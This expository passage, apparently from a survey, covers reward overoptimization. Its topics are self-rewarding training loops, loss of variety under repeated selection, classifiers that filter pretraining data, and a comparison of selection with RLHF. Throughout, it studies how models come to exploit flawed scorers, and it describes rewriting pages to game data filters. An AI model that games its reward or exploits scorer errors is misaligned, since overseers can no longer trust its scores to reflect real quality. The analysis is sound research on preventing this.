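*FormulaSPIN* (2026) reports a similar plateau for a model that learns to write spreadsheet formulas partly from its own output. On one test, accuracy rose from 63.4 to 69.1 percent over the first four rounds, then stayed near 69 percent.

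### Models that score themselves

In the loops described so far, the correct answers or the rules of a game come from outside the model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade its own answers and trained it on pairs of better and worse ones. After three rounds, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4 0613 and Claude 2 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses a language model as judge. The Llama 2 model also became better at grading.

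Training a model on its own scores can shift probability toward the answers it already favors without adding information. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes the case where an answer's reward is its own log probability. If each round multiplies an answer's probability by e^reward, the probability is squared, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. It will give the first answer 69 percent of the time after one round, 84 percent after two and 96 percent after three. This improves accuracy if the first answer is right, but otherwise makes the error more frequent.

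*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to keep the judge improving by having the model also evaluate its own judgments. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) tested models trained on their own grades for three rounds. The table shows how often the first paper's judges agreed with humans, and the second paper's length-corrected win rates against a reference model.

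| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with humans, self-rewarding | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Agreement with humans, meta-rewarding | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Win rate, Llama 3 8B | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% | not tested |
| Win rate, Zephyr 7B | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% | not tested |

Both judges agreed with humans most in the second round. The drop in win rates may have another cause. The researchers used the same prompts in every round and suspect that new ones would have helped. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) likewise notes that training dynamics can make self-training regress even when the reward model is not misaligned.

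*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a newer loop in which a teacher model writes the problems, checks the data and teaches the current model. The teacher's weights are a running average of the current model's weights over many training steps. This filters out brief fluctuations, so only improvements that persist across batches should enter the teacher, but a consistent mistake in the checks would persist too.

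### What happens to variety

When every round selects by the same fixed score, the model's outputs become more alike. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) represents this process as people repeatedly choosing among generated images. In each round, people see K samples and pick one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The next model copies the distribution of picks exactly. Such loops can arise unplanned, since users of the image generator Midjourney choose among four pictures, and some of their choices have entered public training datasets.

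The researchers proved that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r)/e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward the original model can reach. The average keeps rising as long as rewards vary, but it cannot exceed e^(r*), so the variance must shrink to zero. When K is very large, t rounds multiply each output's original probability by e^(t·r), apart from rescaling. An output with one more point of reward than another gains a factor of about 22,000 over it in ten rounds.

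If the original model can reach the top reward, the outputs that earn it remain in their original proportions to one another. A pass-or-fail score therefore preserves variety among passing answers in theory, while a finely graded score can leave only one answer.

Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When they rewarded pictures that a classifier rated as likely to show an airplane, the model produced almost only airplanes after ten rounds. In another run, they rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. The number of pictures in each class still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

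Repeated rounds of selection and training can make a model's outputs much less varied without lowering its accuracy. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trained models to choose which of their own parts to update when learning new text. In one version, the number of distinct outputs per 100 fell from 82 in the second round to 5 in the fourth, while accuracy rose from 35.4 to 36.5 percent. In another setting, accuracy collapsed to 6.7 percent in the third round.

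### Adding fresh human data

Mixing human data into every round can stop the compounding. Let s be the share of selected samples in the training data, with human data making up the rest. If no output is more than M times as likely as in the human data, then after the next round it is at most (1 − s) + s·K·M times as likely. When s is below 1/K, this limit settles at

M = (1 − s)/(1 − s·K).

The KL divergence from the human data therefore never exceeds ln M, the bound Ferbach and colleagues proved. With four samples per choice and selected outputs making up a tenth of the training data, no output ever becomes more than 1.5 times as likely as it is in the human data. If selected outputs make up a fifth, the limit is 4 times, and at a quarter or more there is no limit.

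Suppose the loop in the exploit example uses best-of-4 sampling. If selected answers make up a tenth of the training data in each round, exploits never exceed 1.5 answers in 10,000. If selected answers make up half, exploits reach about 30 percent of the output after 12 rounds and eventually 46 percent, even though the other half of the data is human. In this second case, each round roughly doubles the share of exploits while they are rare, because selection makes them four times as frequent in half of the data.

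The CIFAR-10 experiment was more encouraging. When selected images made up a third of the training data, the classes stayed about equally common while the reward rose and then stabilized. But balance among ten common classes is little evidence about rare exploits, and the bound applies at that one-third share only when people choose between two images.

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, study a loop that instead blends the log probabilities of the selected and original models. They prove that it converges to a compromise between winning comparisons and staying close to the original. If the selected model has weight α and scores don't tie, a model equivalent to best-of-m sampling becomes equivalent to best-of-(1 − α + α·n·m) in the next round. The equivalent number of samples converges only when α is below 1/n, the same threshold as for mixed data.

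A second score can also preserve some variety without human data. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) use one reward for a share q of the choices and another for the rest. The model ends up dividing its output between the best answers for each reward, in proportions close to q and 1 − q, if each reward scores its own group much higher and no other answer keeps gaining from the combined selection. A compromise answer can break the second condition if, with two well-separated groups, it is within 0.69 points of both maximum rewards, because it would then take share from both groups. Using two rewards protects variety more than quality, since an answer that gets the top score by exploiting a flaw in one reward can take over that reward's share.

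Two other recent papers cover loops with more participants. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models selection first by a model's owner and then by the public. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) finds that more human selection consistently improves a model's long-run alignment with preferences when the model trains in isolation, but can help or hurt when several models train on one another's selected outputs.

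### Refreshing the scorer

Developers can also collect new ratings of the current model's answers and train a new scorer before each round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds of reinforcement learning. In place of human raters, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled answers to 1,000 instructions per round. The language model being trained had 410 million parameters, and most of the scorers had 70 million.

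In the first round, true quality, as measured by the large reward model, collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. With refreshed scorers, quality stayed well above the collapsed level, even when each new scorer learned only from the latest 1,000 instructions, so the relevance of the new data mattered as well as the amount. Training on the data from all rounds worked best. Averaging old and new scorers added little at first, but helped more when the scorers had 160 million parameters. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

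The starting point of each round mattered as much as the scorer. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the latest model instead, the model overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average true quality no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the two models allowed steady improvement but could not fix the worst runs. A better scorer can correct future selection, but the model may already have lost the variety it needs to produce good answers.

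*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had predicted that new scorers would reduce the loss if each one guided only a short part of the training. The failure of continued training doesn't refute this prediction, because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, long enough to overoptimize before they switched to the next scorer.

Refreshing the scorer works partly because selection makes exploits common enough to notice. In the exploit example, a batch of 2,000 answers from the original model would have only an 18 percent chance of containing any exploits. After three rounds of best-of-10 sampling, about 190 of 2,000 answers would be exploits, and accurate raters could teach the next scorer to reject them. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the labels were accurate by construction because the model that supplied them also defined true quality. Human raters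 who fail to notice invented sources will probably miss them in every round, and their ratings will train each new scorer to reward invented sources.

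## Quality classifiers that choose training data

Developers also use classifiers to select the web pages that a language model imitates in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. People wrote most of these pages, and developers select them before training the model. This selection is still among the strongest in common use, because the filters often discard more than 90% of the available text.

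### From reference text to a training set

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The developer picks a reference set of text considered good, such as Wikipedia articles, and draws an equal number of ordinary web pages.
2. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. Its output for a page, between 0 and 1, estimates how likely the page is to come from the reference set. This is the proxy score.
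3. A program scores every page and keeps the top share.
4. The language model trains on the remaining pages with the ordinary imitation penalty.

If a page has probability p_ref in the reference set and p_web on the web, an ideal classifier gives it a score of p_ref/(p_ref + p_web). Its ranking depends only on the ratio p_ref/p_web, so the filter favors text that is unusual on the web as well as typical of the reference set. Suppose recipes make up 10 percent of the reference set and 5 percent of the web, while chemistry tutorials make up 1 percent and 0.01 percent. Recipes score 0.67 and tutorials 0.99, although recipes are ten times as common in the reference set.

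A model can copy the filtered pages perfectly and still reproduce the classifier's bias. Suppose first-person posts make up 30 percent of the web, and the filter keeps 2 percent of them and 15 percent of other pages. First-person posts are then 5.4 percent of the training data, and a perfect imitator produces them at the same rate. Only a comparison with unfiltered pages would show that the filter had removed most of the first-person writing.

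### How strongly the filters select

OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, used the same type of filter. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset DCLM-Baseline, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) introduced FineWeb-Edu. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) reports the filtering for Naver's Korean and English model.

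The table puts these filters on the scale used for best-of-n sampling.

| Filter | Share kept | Highest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n with the same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, classifier | 24% | 4.2 | at most 1.4 | 10 |
| DCLM-Baseline, classifier | 10% | 10 | 2.3 | 26 |
| FineWeb-Edu, classifier | 8.7% | 12 | 2.4 | 30 |
| DCLM-Baseline, all steps | 1.6% | 63 | 4.1 | 170 |
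| HyperCLOVA X THINK, all pages | 1.4% | 74 | 4.3 | 200 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3% | 79 | at most 4.4 | 210 |
| HyperCLOVA X THINK, general web pages | 0.27% | 370 | 5.9 | 1,000 |

The rows for all steps include rules that remove spam, unwanted languages and duplicates, so the classifier accounts for only part of the selection. GPT-3 and The Pile used a random rule instead of a fixed threshold. For each page, the rule draws a random number from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and keeps the page if the number exceeds 1 minus the score. A page with a perfect score always passes, and one with a score of 0 passes with probability 1/2^α, where α sets how strict the filter is. The Pile used α = 3, which keeps one in eight pages with a score of 0. The random rule preserves some variety in the data and gives a smaller KL divergence than a fixed threshold with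 the same acceptance rate.

Removing duplicates can also change the quality of a dataset, even though it uses no quality score. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their web crawls, the 10% of an old crawl that remained was worse than the 90% they removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, similarly found that pages with many copies tend to be better, perhaps because people copy what they find useful.

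### What counted as quality

The quality filter for GPT-3's training data favored text that resembled books, Wikipedia and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) reports that OpenAI supported the filter by measuring how well models predicted held-out text, but gave no detailed analysis. The published evidence therefore doesn't show how much the filter improved GPT-3's benchmark results.

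Li and colleagues tested such choices by training models with identical settings on differently filtered data. The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters. Core is an average score over 22 tasks, where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where guessing scores 25.

| Reference text | Share kept | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
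| Instruction examples and popular Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText2, similar to GPT-3's choice | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2, pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Changing the reference text moved the Core score by up to 6.3 points, and changing the threshold moved it by 2.3. The MMLU scores are too close to chance to be informative at this scale. In a separate comparison with smaller models, filtering rule-cleaned web text with the best classifier raised Core from 27.5 to 30.2. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use in identifying good training data.

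FineWeb-Edu defines quality as educational value. Penedo and colleagues told Meta's Llama 3 to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, focusing on material for grade school and middle school. They trained a small classifier to predict these ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the filter raised accuracy from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions.

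The filtered data contained more about education and history and less about business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on it was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but worse at predicting ordinary web text and social media. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and performance on other tests, such as one on everyday situations.

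Newer filters still beat random selection. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports significant gains on eight tasks for models trained on 172 billion tokens. Its filter also did better than the FineWeb-Edu method, but the paper calls that comparison inconclusive because the two filters used ratings from different language models.

### When stricter filtering hurts

Gao, who was later first author on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how strictly training data can be filtered. The classifier compared web pages with OpenWebText2, and the random rule used six values of α, which discarded between 41 and 93 percent of pages. Each setting produced a 40-gigabyte training set, so stricter filters started from more raw text. Gao trained a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set.

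Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. The strictest filter produced the best model on almost none of the tasks. A shortage of text can't explain the fall, because every model had the same amount. However, several tasks showed no clear trend, and the error bars cover only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs.

A loss of variety seems to explain the result better than regressional Goodhart, which Gao suspects. In the simple noise model, regressional effects only reduce the gain from selection and never reverse it. But the filter was also removing whole kinds of text that differed from OpenWebText2. The share of book-like pages stayed roughly constant until the filter had discarded about 60 percent of the data, then dropped sharply, and pages resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. A model needs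 variety, so a training set can get worse even if each page in it, judged alone, is as good as before.

The DCLM results appear to conflict with this, since performance still improved when the filter went from keeping 20 percent of the data to keeping 10 percent. Gao's strictest filter kept 6.9 percent, which is not much stricter, so the choice of reference text probably matters more. Gao used OpenWebText2, which did worst of the four reference sets that Li and colleagues compared. As with best-of-n sampling, how strictly data can be filtered without doing harm depends on the scorer.

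### Whose writing passes

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Opinion pieces about the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. The classifier therefore had an unintended preference for length, as in the earlier examples.

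Newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas also scored higher. Each effect was modest, but they add up. By the paper's estimates, a school in a fully urban county, where half the adults nearby have degrees, scores about 8 points higher than a similar school in an area that is 60 percent rural, where a fifth have degrees and homes cost a quarter as much. These factors explained only 14 percent of the variation in scores between schools.

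The scores agreed poorly with other standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. On 12,100 English-test essays, the classifier's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners', and the essay question predicted the classifier's score far better than the grade did. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction. A model trained to imitate the selected text would be as likely to copy an unreliable news article as a reliable one in the same style.

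Classifiers trained on a language model's ratings have similar weaknesses. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three classifiers, 5 to 7 percent of pages went from rejected to accepted, which is a lot for filters that accept only about a tenth of the text. Some of the increase may be deserved, since clearer presentation helps readers learn. But anyone who wants to place material in future training data could use the same method, which would turn a selection error into adversarial Goodhart.

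The ratings may be too generous. Human annotators scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model did. These pages came from those whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

### Why filtered text is not a copy of the reference text

Developers often describe the filter as a substitute for more reference text. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered to different degrees. With most reference sets, accuracy on school science questions improved as the filter tightened. The models' ability to predict the reference text improved at first and then declined. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters made the models worse at predicting the reference text than using no filter.

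This happens because the classifier gives higher scores to text that is unusual on the web. It also scores some documents in the reference set higher than others. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into ten groups by score. As filtering became stricter, models predicted the top group steadily better and the bottom group much worse. The top group was also closer to the benchmark questions.

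In another experiment, they used the top 20 percent of web text as a new, very large reference set. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1 percent accuracy on the benchmark. They then trained a second classifier to recognize text from the set. A model trained on the top 1 percent of the web by the new scores reached 53.8 percent, so the filtered text was better training data for this benchmark than the reference set itself.

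The researchers also tested whether the score measures quality in a general sense. A model trained on clean data might predict even dirty data better than a model trained on the dirty data, because clean examples are easier to learn from. This mostly held when the researchers made text dirty by shuffling its words, but not for text ranked by the classifier. They conclude that the scores mainly measure closeness to the benchmarks, and that filtering is useful for removing bad text rather than finding a small, ideal core.

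### Benchmarks as a second proxy

Developers judge filters by benchmark scores, so a classifier's score is a proxy for benchmark performance, which is itself a proxy for how useful a model will be. A filter that favors explanations and exam-like questions can raise benchmark accuracy while making the model worse at casual conversation or business writing, which the usual tests don't measure. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated only on academic benchmarks and that tests closer to actual use might be more reliable.

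Simple leakage of test questions doesn't seem to explain the gains. Li and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for questions from MMLU and another benchmark, and scores did not fall when they removed the matches and trained again.

Some newer methods optimize for benchmarks more directly. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) select pages by how well they match benchmark examples. *MiniCPM4* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that text which improves a model's performance is also good reference text for a classifier. It refines the classifier over several rounds, each of which gives the benchmark more influence over what the model imitates.

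When a developer tests many filters and keeps the one with the highest score, that score tends to overstate the filter's quality, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten filters are equally good, and benchmark scores vary randomly between training runs with a standard deviation of half a point. The winner will appear, on average, about 0.8 points better than it is. The DCLM project ran 416 baseline experiments, and Li and colleagues write that they could not sufficiently explore variation between runs, so small differences in their results may be noise. The large gaps between reference sets are harder to explain this way.

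### The threshold depends on training length

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied when this repetition cancels the benefit of filtering. They trained models to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A common filter kept the 10% of pairs whose captions best fitted the images.

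After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data led the one trained on the unfiltered pool by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million, by which point the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pool was better. The best threshold for another filter also loosened as training got longer, from the top 10 to 20 percent in the shortest runs to the top 40 percent in the longest.

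Their model assumes that error falls with the number of examples n as a·n^b + d, where b is negative and d is the error that no amount of data removes. The size of b measures how useful the data are. After k repetitions it shrinks to

b · (1/2)^(k/τ),

so τ is the number of repetitions that halves the usefulness. If good data start with a b twice as large as that of mediocre data, then after τ repetitions they teach the model no more than mediocre data it has never seen. A developer should loosen the filter at about that point.

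Language models usually repeat their data far less, but the best filter still depends on scale. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best share of the data to keep rose from 3 percent for small training runs to 30 percent for runs with a thousand times as much computation, even though no text was repeated. They tested only four shares, so these figures are rough. The best share rose much more gradually when they trained a model of fixed size for longer, which suggests that larger models learn more from noisy text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the best number of repetitions depends mostly on the subject, and that for mathematics it increases with model size.

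In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on small random samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of those samples, and measured how well the models predicted three cleaner datasets. They tested five filters only on the smallest sample. On that sample, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with no filter. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered data never caught up with most of those trained on filtered data.

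Large models even benefited from some deliberately damaged text. Adding documents with their words in random order improved a 330-million-parameter model after enough training, because the shuffled documents still showed which words occur together. They worsened the model's predictions only at the start of a document, where it cannot yet tell whether the text is shuffled. Mohri and colleagues expect false text that looks like good text to harm models of any size. For example, many pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would teach the model that false claim.

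They estimate that the full 240-trillion-token archive would become better training data than a standard rule-filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. This extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and it concerns how well a model predicts text, not how it behaves. A model trained on the whole web can recognize and continue good writing, but by default it also produces spam and abuse in the proportions found on the web. Developers would then have to select later, through prompting, fine-tuning or the quality labels discussed earlier.

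### Filtering for safety

A filter can also remove toxic text instead of low-quality text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of filter. Removing toxic pages made a model less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognizing it and at answering questions in most subjects. Filtering for quality improved question answering in nearly every subject and made the model better at recognizing toxic text, but also more likely to write it.

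So a high quality score gave no protection against a harm it didn't measure. The toxicity filter also had a drawback, since a model that has seen few insults has little basis for detecting them. A developer who needs a model to moderate online discussions might prefer to keep toxic pages in pretraining and change the model's behavior afterwards. Mohri and colleagues cite researchers who argue that pretraining on toxic data makes toxic behavior easier to remove later.

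### Choosing instruction examples

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on datasets of example instructions and answers. These datasets are small enough for people or large language models to judge each example. In 2023 a team led by Meta researchers fine-tuned LIMA, a model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of comparisons. This suggests that a pretrained model needs few examples to learn how to answer, if the examples are good.

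For AlpaGasus, another model from 2023, ChatGPT scored 52,000 machine-written examples and the developers kept about 9,000. That selection has a density ratio of nearly 6 and a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats. GPT-4 judged the resulting model better than one trained on all the examples. OpenAI made both ChatGPT and GPT-4, so shared preferences may account for part of the gain.

Such results don't always hold at larger scale. In 2025 Ivison and colleagues selected up to 2.5 million instruction examples from pools of up to 5.8 million and tested the trained models on seven tasks. Many selection methods did worse than random choice, and some got worse as the pool grew. Picking the same number of examples from a larger pool means accepting a smaller fraction of it, which we would expect to hurt results if the highest scores often go to the wrong examples. The best method selected examples whose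 internal representations in a language model resembled those of the target tasks.

Developers now often combine several checks. For *HyperCLOVA X THINK*, programs first test whether mathematical answers have the right format and whether code compiles, then remove examples in the wrong language. Language models judge the rest, and further filters select by quality and difficulty. Compiling code is a check that is hard to fool, but it doesn't test whether the program does what the user asked, so that part of the selection still depends on a language model's judgment.

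## Whether selection is safer than reinforcement learning

In December 2022, researchers commenting on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022) debated whether the same flawed scorer does more damage when used for selection or for reinforcement learning. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scorer is a reward model trained on human ratings.

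A commenter called davidad argued for selection because raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive made-up answer to "I don't know". In human writing, answers that look well reasoned are more often right, and an imitator reproduces that link. Filtering the imitator's answers preserves the link, while reinforcement learning may break it by training the model to give answers that look well reasoned whether or not they are right.

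Erik Jenner gave a similar example, in which scores and true values follow bell curves and are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples will on average score 3.24 standard deviations above the mean and have a true value 1.62 standard deviations above the mean. Training could reach the same score by raising every answer's score without making any answer better, which would be causal Goodhart, a failure that pure selection avoids.

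Buck replied that reinforcement learning normally includes a KL penalty, which makes its optimum a reweighting of the base model's answers too. The relationship between scores and true value would determine which method does worse at a given score.

### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain the result behind this reply. With a penalty of strength β, the optimum reweights the base model π₀ in the same way as advantage-weighted regression:

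π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an optimal policy π* proportional to π₀ · e^(r/β), where π₀ is the base model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This is Bayes' rule with π₀ as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. The training objective, average reward minus β · KL(π, π₀), equals β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π*), where Z is the normalizing constant, so training moves the model π toward π*. Filtering is the same kind of update, with a likelihood of 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest.

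In Jenner's example, the KL penalty preserves the correlation between score and true value, as selection does. Raising the average score by 3.24 standard deviations without changing true value requires a KL divergence of 7.0 nats from the base distribution. Raising true value by 1.62 standard deviations at the same time requires only 5.2 nats, because high-scoring answers of average value are rarer in the base distribution than high-scoring answers of above-average value. The penalized optimum therefore raises both. Without a penalty, the optimal policy produces only the top-scoring output, which Korbak and colleagues consider undesirable even with a perfect scorer.

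Real training may not reach π*. Sam Marks described a model with three parts: one produces answers that are both true and persuasive, one produces answers that are only true, and one produces answers that are only persuasive. Filtering this model's answers for persuasiveness also favors true ones. But if training can change only how much each part contributes, it ends up using only the most persuasive part, which may be the one that ignores truth. Paul Christiano objected that this model cannot produce the reweighted distribution, and that with a KL penalty, training can miss that distribution only because of such a limit. Marks himself doubted that the example explains observed overoptimization, which also occurs with best-of-n sampling.

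Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't yet explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their formula gives this relation, with a gain of σ√(2·KL). But the formula describes the optimum for each value of β, and a model need not pass through these optima during training.

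### Differences in the amount of optimization

Reinforcement learning usually moves a model further from the base model than best-of-n sampling does. LawrenceC, another commenter, wrote that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences 30 nats or more from the base model, and that best-of-n sampling would need about ten trillion samples to get that far. LawrenceC added that sampling on that scale would not clearly be safe either.

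Gao and colleagues found that selection and reinforcement learning give similar true quality when they reach the same proxy score, which removes much of selection's apparent advantage. davidad objected that this comparison misses the gap between a quick human rating and the judgment of a research group with unlimited time. Rohin Shah expected selection to have worse extremal problems, because it can raise scores only by picking increasingly extreme outputs, while reinforcement learning can change how the model produces its answers.

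The compute needed for a large n keeps best-of-n sampling weak, but training on the selected answers removes this protection. If the model learns to copy the selected answers perfectly after each round, fourteen rounds of best-of-10 sampling are equivalent to one round of best-of-100-trillion. They reach a KL divergence of 31 nats from the original model with only 140 samples per prompt. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that rejection-sampling fine-tuning often performs nearly as well as stronger reinforcement learning methods. With a flawed scorer, this fine-tuning may also exploit errors nearly as much as those methods do.

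*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to limit optimization by any method. It proves that an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes can be safe only if the proxy contains at least D/p bits of information about what its designer wants. D is a KL divergence that grows with the gap between a safe level of true value and the level that results from optimizing an arbitrary goal. p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments.

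Suppose the safe level is 0.5, an arbitrary goal gives 0.001 and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is feasible. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger in practice. For a coding agent, they suggest that each safe outcome takes terabytes to specify and that there are millions or billions of them. The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others. Human preferences are probably more regular than this, so the true requirement could be much smaller.

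They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can help if a KL penalty keeps optimization weak enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their penalized agent follows the same exponential formula as π*, so the result supports light selection as much as light reinforcement learning. But their agent starts from uninformed behavior, which is harmless because it is incompetent, whereas an imitator of people starts out competent.

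Marklund and colleagues classify imitation as a "deontological" objective because it judges actions directly, so their theorem doesn't cover it. Selecting an imitator's actions by their outcomes reintroduces the kind of score the theorem covers. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when a trained model with fixed weights is safe.

### Differences in how the methods use scores

LawrenceC gave an example in which the choice of method matters a lot. Suppose a model can write a million normal sentences, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence that mistakenly scores 100,000. It is equally likely to write any of them. The table compares selection and training methods.

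| Method | Average score of normal sentences | Chance of the adversarial sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Keep only scores above 99 | 99.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best-of-100 sampling | 99.0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| KL-penalized optimum, β = 21,700 | 50.04 | 1 in 10,000 |
| KL-penalized optimum, β = 7,200 | 50.1 | 1 in 2 |
| KL-penalized optimum, scores capped at 100, β = 1 | 99.0 | 1 in 10,000 |

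Without a cap on the scores, no KL penalty strength works, because the adversarial sentence dominates before the normal ones improve noticeably. The theorems of Kwa and colleagues describe a general form of this problem for heavy-tailed scores. The size of the error doesn't matter for a filter or best-of-n sampling, because neither uses how far a score exceeds the others. But capping the scores makes the KL-penalized optimum as safe as best-of-100 sampling. The danger comes from using the size of the scores, which soft best-of-n sampling also does.

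Reducing the differences between scores can slow reinforcement learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a perfectly accurate ranking is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning by policy gradient, which adjusts the model in small steps according to reward, they prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as 1/V^(1/3), where V is the variance of the rewards across the model's own answers. Cutting V to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

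They tested this on Pythia-2.8b, using a larger reward model to define true quality. A scorer that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate scorers that separated answers more widely. Over longer training, however, true quality leveled off sooner with a flawed scorer and could decline. A scorer that works well for selection can therefore work poorly for reinforcement learning, and the scorer that improves quality fastest may not be the safest.

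Selection at run time is also easier to undo. A developer who finds a flaw in the scorer can replace the scorer and sample again, but the flaw's effects remain in the weights after reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on selected answers.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known method for training on human preferences without a separate reward model. It uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rearranging the formula for π* shows that an answer's reward equals β · ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO replaces π* in this expression with the model being trained and puts the result into the usual loss for training a reward model, so the language model itself serves as the reward model.

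In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO and two similar methods still overoptimize. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of the training data. One of the three methods, IPO, showed little or no overoptimization at the largest size.

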